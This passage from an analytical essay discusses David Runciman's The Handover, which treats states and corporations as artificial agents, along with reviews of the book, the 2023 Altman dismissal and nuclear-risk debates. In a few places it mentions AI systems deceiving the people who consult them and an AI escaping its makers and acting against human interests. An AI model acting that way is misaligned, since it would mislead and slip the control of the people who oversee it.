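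Runciman settles on calling the state an artificial agent. Its decisions may be no wiser than one person's, but they have far larger consequences. The term builds on the idea of an artificial person, which he had debated with Skinner, though he is now less interested in who owns an action than in how large its effects can be.

Runciman leaves out ancient Rome, although it was powerful and lasted longer than any state that exists today, because nobody could easily set up a second Rome somewhere else. Modern states and corporations, by contrast, follow a blueprint that works in very different places. Denmark and South Korea have so little else in common, he argues, that the blueprint must help to explain why both are prosperous. He thinks modern organisations are like robots because they can work wherever they are and whoever staffs them.

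Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when AI transforms human life. Runciman calls this the Second Singularity, because he thinks modern states and corporations have already brought about a comparable change, which he calls the First Singularity. Over the past two centuries, economic growth took off after thousands of years of being slow, and life expectancy more than doubled. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Handover*, mistook the First Singularity for a future phase in which machines do people's work.

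His claim about causes is more modest than the name suggests. He lists capitalism, the Industrial Revolution and luck among the usual explanations, and says only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change. That claim is easy to defend, but it doesn't establish how much of the change states and corporations explain.

States and corporations also built AI. In the November 2023 conversation with Lewis, Runciman traced the internet to American military research and argued that only states can waste so much money on failed projects, because taxpayers bail them out. Companies are good at growth. Jeff Bezos took the old idea of selling books by post and built a company that could do it on an enormous scale.

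Runciman expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI, with China, the United States, the European Union and India each taking a different approach. He also fears that states and corporations will cooperate with AI. All three may have more in common with one another than with people, and together they could shut people out of important decisions. He thinks people will have to pick sides among these artificial agents, because they will have little power on their own.

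He therefore applies the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful artificial system pursue what people want, to institutions as well as to AI. In a New Yorker review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* (2023), Gideon Lewis-Kraus quotes Runciman on a mismatch between what these artificial persons are driven to do and what the planet needs. States are like machines that people cannot switch off, because people either depend on them too much or cannot find the switch. Corporations are like machines that copy themselves until nobody can regulate them. After considering various ways the world might end, Runciman concludes that the biggest risk is "artificial persons gone wrong".

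### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, three days after *The Handover* came out in the United States, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and Altman had become the public face of AI. Runciman discussed the dismissal with Lewis before anyone knew how it would end, and joked that it was a bit as if ChatGPT had fired Altman.

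OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a profit-making business. Its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission and did not have to maximise returns for investors. By Runciman's account, three of the six directors had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and feared that AI might kill everyone. They thought Altman was too interested in money, and needed only one more vote to remove him. Microsoft, one of the largest investors, had a minute's warning of his removal.

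Runciman concluded that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in its machines or the brains of its staff. He said that Altman could be the smartest man in the world and a majority of the board could still fire him.

Altman was back within five days. Almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. The rules let the board fire Altman but could not make the decision last. His influence over the staff mattered more than Runciman had acknowledged. Lewis had raised this possibility in the same conversation, when she asked what OpenAI would be worth without him.

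Altman's return does less damage to the book's argument. The employees' threat to leave was credible because another corporation had the money and computers to hire them, and Runciman had told Lewis that even Altman could not succeed without corporate power. The board was also the closest thing OpenAI had to an off switch, and it failed because too many people depended on the company continuing. Runciman fears that states will be hard to switch off for the same reason.

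### Answers and decisions

Runciman's main practical advice is to let machines supply answers but not take decisions, a distinction he draws from his reading of Hobbes. Runciman compares the state to a set of dice, which will settle a question, though not necessarily correctly. Hobbes wanted such a mechanism because endless disagreement about who was in charge led to war. A more accurate machine would not end that disagreement unless people also accepted its right to decide, and they would still want someone to hold responsible when it went wrong.

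According to Oliver Eagleton's *David Runciman's armchair politics* (2023), a hostile review for the New Statesman, Runciman thinks that giving AI more political power would produce better answers but worse accountability. He thinks that giving the public a larger part in government would improve accountability but produce worse answers.

Lewis-Kraus doubts that the distinction can hold. An AI might deceive the people who consult it, and even an honest answer can quickly turn into a decision. He wonders whether the Cold War officers who declined to start a nuclear exchange would have held out against a state that relied on a machine's advice. A defender of Runciman could say that the distinction is still worth enforcing even if it is blurred, for instance by requiring a named person to approve each serious decision, with enough time and information to refuse.

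One of Runciman's own examples shows how hard that is. In 2023 the Guardian published *The end of work*, an essay on which jobs will survive AI. Doug Belshaw's *Jobs, AI, and human worth* quotes it at length and identifies it as an extract from a book by Runciman. The essay starts from a 2017 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who gave sports officials a 98% chance of losing their work to computers within twenty years. Tennis adopted the Hawk-Eye camera system for line calls in 2006, but Runciman observed that sports still employed many officials because organisers wanted their games to look human.

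Hawk-Eye began as a way for players to challenge a line judge's call. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with the system. Once everybody knew the machine was more accurate, it was hard to justify letting a person overrule it. This supports Lewis-Kraus, though a line call is an unusually easy case because the ball is either in or out, while the question of whether to go to war has no such answer.

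Elsewhere in the essay, Runciman expects plenty of work for people who deal with other people. Hospitals, for example, will need managers, lawyers and ethicists to supervise how doctors use machines. He is more worried about clerks, paralegals and others who gather information out of public view. He concludes from the Industrial Revolution that new jobs will appear, though that is little comfort to those who lose the old ones. He calls history only a partial guide, because organisations might start to put machines ahead of people, or let machines take their most important decisions.

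### AI safety and existential risk

In a passage that Lewis-Kraus quotes, Runciman says people who work on AI safety "overestimate the worth of human intelligence" and so underestimate what stands in its way. He made the same point to Lewis about Silicon Valley, where people like to credit a company's success to a founder's brilliant idea. He said that someone with a brilliant idea but no organisation will take over nothing but their own shed.

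He also told Lewis that people who study dangers that could end humanity worry mainly about AI, climate change, nuclear war, and deliberate or accidental releases of disease. All four, he said, are in the hands of states and corporations. If killer robots ever came, it would be because people had lost control of the political and economic machines behind them. He thought nuclear war was the most neglected of the four. The button that people imagine a mad leader pressing works only because a state has built a large system to carry out the order.

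AI could make nuclear deterrence more dangerous. Runciman described deterrence as a game of chicken, the comparison he had used for democracies in *The Confidence Trap*. A country gains an advantage if its rival believes it will not swerve, and a machine has no qualms that would make it swerve. He thought this was why China was investing so heavily in AI weapons, with a possible confrontation over Taiwan in mind. He did not give evidence about China's motives, but the same reasoning applies to any nuclear power, and if both sides follow it, neither will back down.

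Lewis-Kraus sees a difference between states and an unaligned AI that Runciman overlooks. States may be persons without scruples, but people run them and they need public consent, so citizens can at least appeal to them. Appeals would have no effect on an AI indifferent to human beings. Lewis-Kraus finds Runciman's treatment of such cases in the concluding chapter perfunctory.

The best reply is that citizens can appeal early to the governments and companies that build AI. Runciman is hopeful about this kind of pressure. He told Lewis that about 100 corporations were responsible, mostly indirectly, for roughly 70% of carbon emissions, though he was unsure of the exact figure. He thought that changing how those companies work would be politically difficult but easier than changing everyone's habits. The reply works as long as companies control their AI systems, but not once an AI has escaped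 them. A system able to move money and hire people would not be held back by lacking an organisation.

### Does it have to be states and corporations?

The political theorist Lea Ypi raised a different objection on a podcast about the book. According to Lewis-Kraus, she reminded Runciman that people could live together in ways other than through today's states and companies. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue something similar in *The Dawn of Everything*, a history of early societies that Runciman disputes in a long footnote.

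Eagleton quotes his bluntest answer, "We get to choose between an imperfect state or no state at all." This is too strong, and it fits badly with his comment to Lewis that whether AI does good or harm depends on how people design the institutions that control it. His argument about copying is a better answer. A new form of collective life would have to spread as easily as the modern state has, and AI is arriving before anybody has found one. Ypi is still right about what is possible in the long run.

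Eagleton, an editor at the New Left Review, complains that Runciman never questions the supremacy of the state. He objects to the "we" in the book's subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, because colonised peoples did not willingly hand over anything, and he calls the process a "smash-and-grab". He also says Runciman never properly defines "artificial", and points out that feudalism also spread widely, long before the modern state.

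Some of Eagleton's criticism is unfair. Runciman's introduction lists global wars and colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations have caused, and his first chapter uses an actor's mask to explain what an artificial person is. But Eagleton is right that force matters to the argument about copying. South Korea, one of Runciman's two examples, was a Japanese colony until 1945 and then spent three years under American military government, so conquest helped shape its institutions, as did a good blueprint. Even the admiring review of *The Handover* in Merion West said Runciman had neglected class domination and profit.

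Eagleton's best example is the invasion of Iraq. Runciman accepts that the British public was right to doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but he does not think a crowd's good judgement about this could settle the wider question of whether to go to war. In this case, though, the public judged better than the state. Runciman could reply that voters can punish a government afterwards but cannot punish a crowd or a machine, although Blair won the next election.

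Paschal Donohoe, then an Irish government minister, enjoyed the book but thought its ideas needed more time. In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, he argues that states and corporations have no life independent of voters and shareholders. The British war loan of 1917, which outlasted almost everyone involved, is a good counterexample. Donohoe also wanted more about how states, corporations and AI will affect one another, and less about jobs and economic development. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because Runciman himself says the relationships among the three will decide people's fate.

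Blake Smith was more convinced. *Cyborgs Old & New*, his review for the Literary Review, praises Runciman for showing that people need states and corporations to restrain AI, but must also repair these institutions because both already use it in ways that reduce people's freedom. Smith also draws out a warning that voters who feel ignored by impersonal institutions may turn to a charismatic populist or a technology boss for a human face, and he expects both to disappoint them. Runciman had said much the same to Lewis about Donald Trump, whom he considered dangerous for making an impersonal state personal.

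### His commentary since 2023

Runciman has said fairly little about AI since *The Handover*, mostly on his podcast. His essays for the London Review of Books between November 2025 and July 2026 covered subjects such as falling birth rates, games and the cult of longevity.

In July 2025 Runciman included "value-free tech" in a podcast series on bad ideas. That year he also talked to the philosopher Shannon Vallor about why AI is a vision of the past rather than the future. An October episode, which he recorded at the Cheltenham Literature Festival with Bruno Maçães and Sarah Wynn-Williams, was closer to the subject of *The Handover*. They discussed who was winning the contests for control between China and America, states and corporations, and AI and humanity.

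He returned to existential risk in 2026, in a series called Where Are We Going? In February he and S. M. Amadae discussed how the danger of nuclear war interacts with AI and climate change. In March he asked Luke Kemp, who had written a history of societal collapse, what makes states and corporations "the agents of doom". An episode on the future of work followed in May. He also recorded a conversation with Sarah O'Connor about whether working together makes machines more like people or people more like machines. These are the concerns of *The Handover*, and he does not seem to have changed the book's theory much as AI has advanced.

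Runciman did not propose the following test of his advice. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, making many choices that nobody individually approved. His advice to keep decisions away from machines has therefore failed in ordinary work, unless he means only decisions serious enough that somebody must answer for them. War is the clearest case of such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If both countries keep their word, each gives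 up the advantage Runciman described in the game of chicken. But the broader agreement appeared in no written statement after the 2026 talks, and neither government can easily check how the other's weapons work. Giving an officer ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might also satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. Runciman's warning about why states want to remove people from these decisions has held up better than his advice on keeping people involved.
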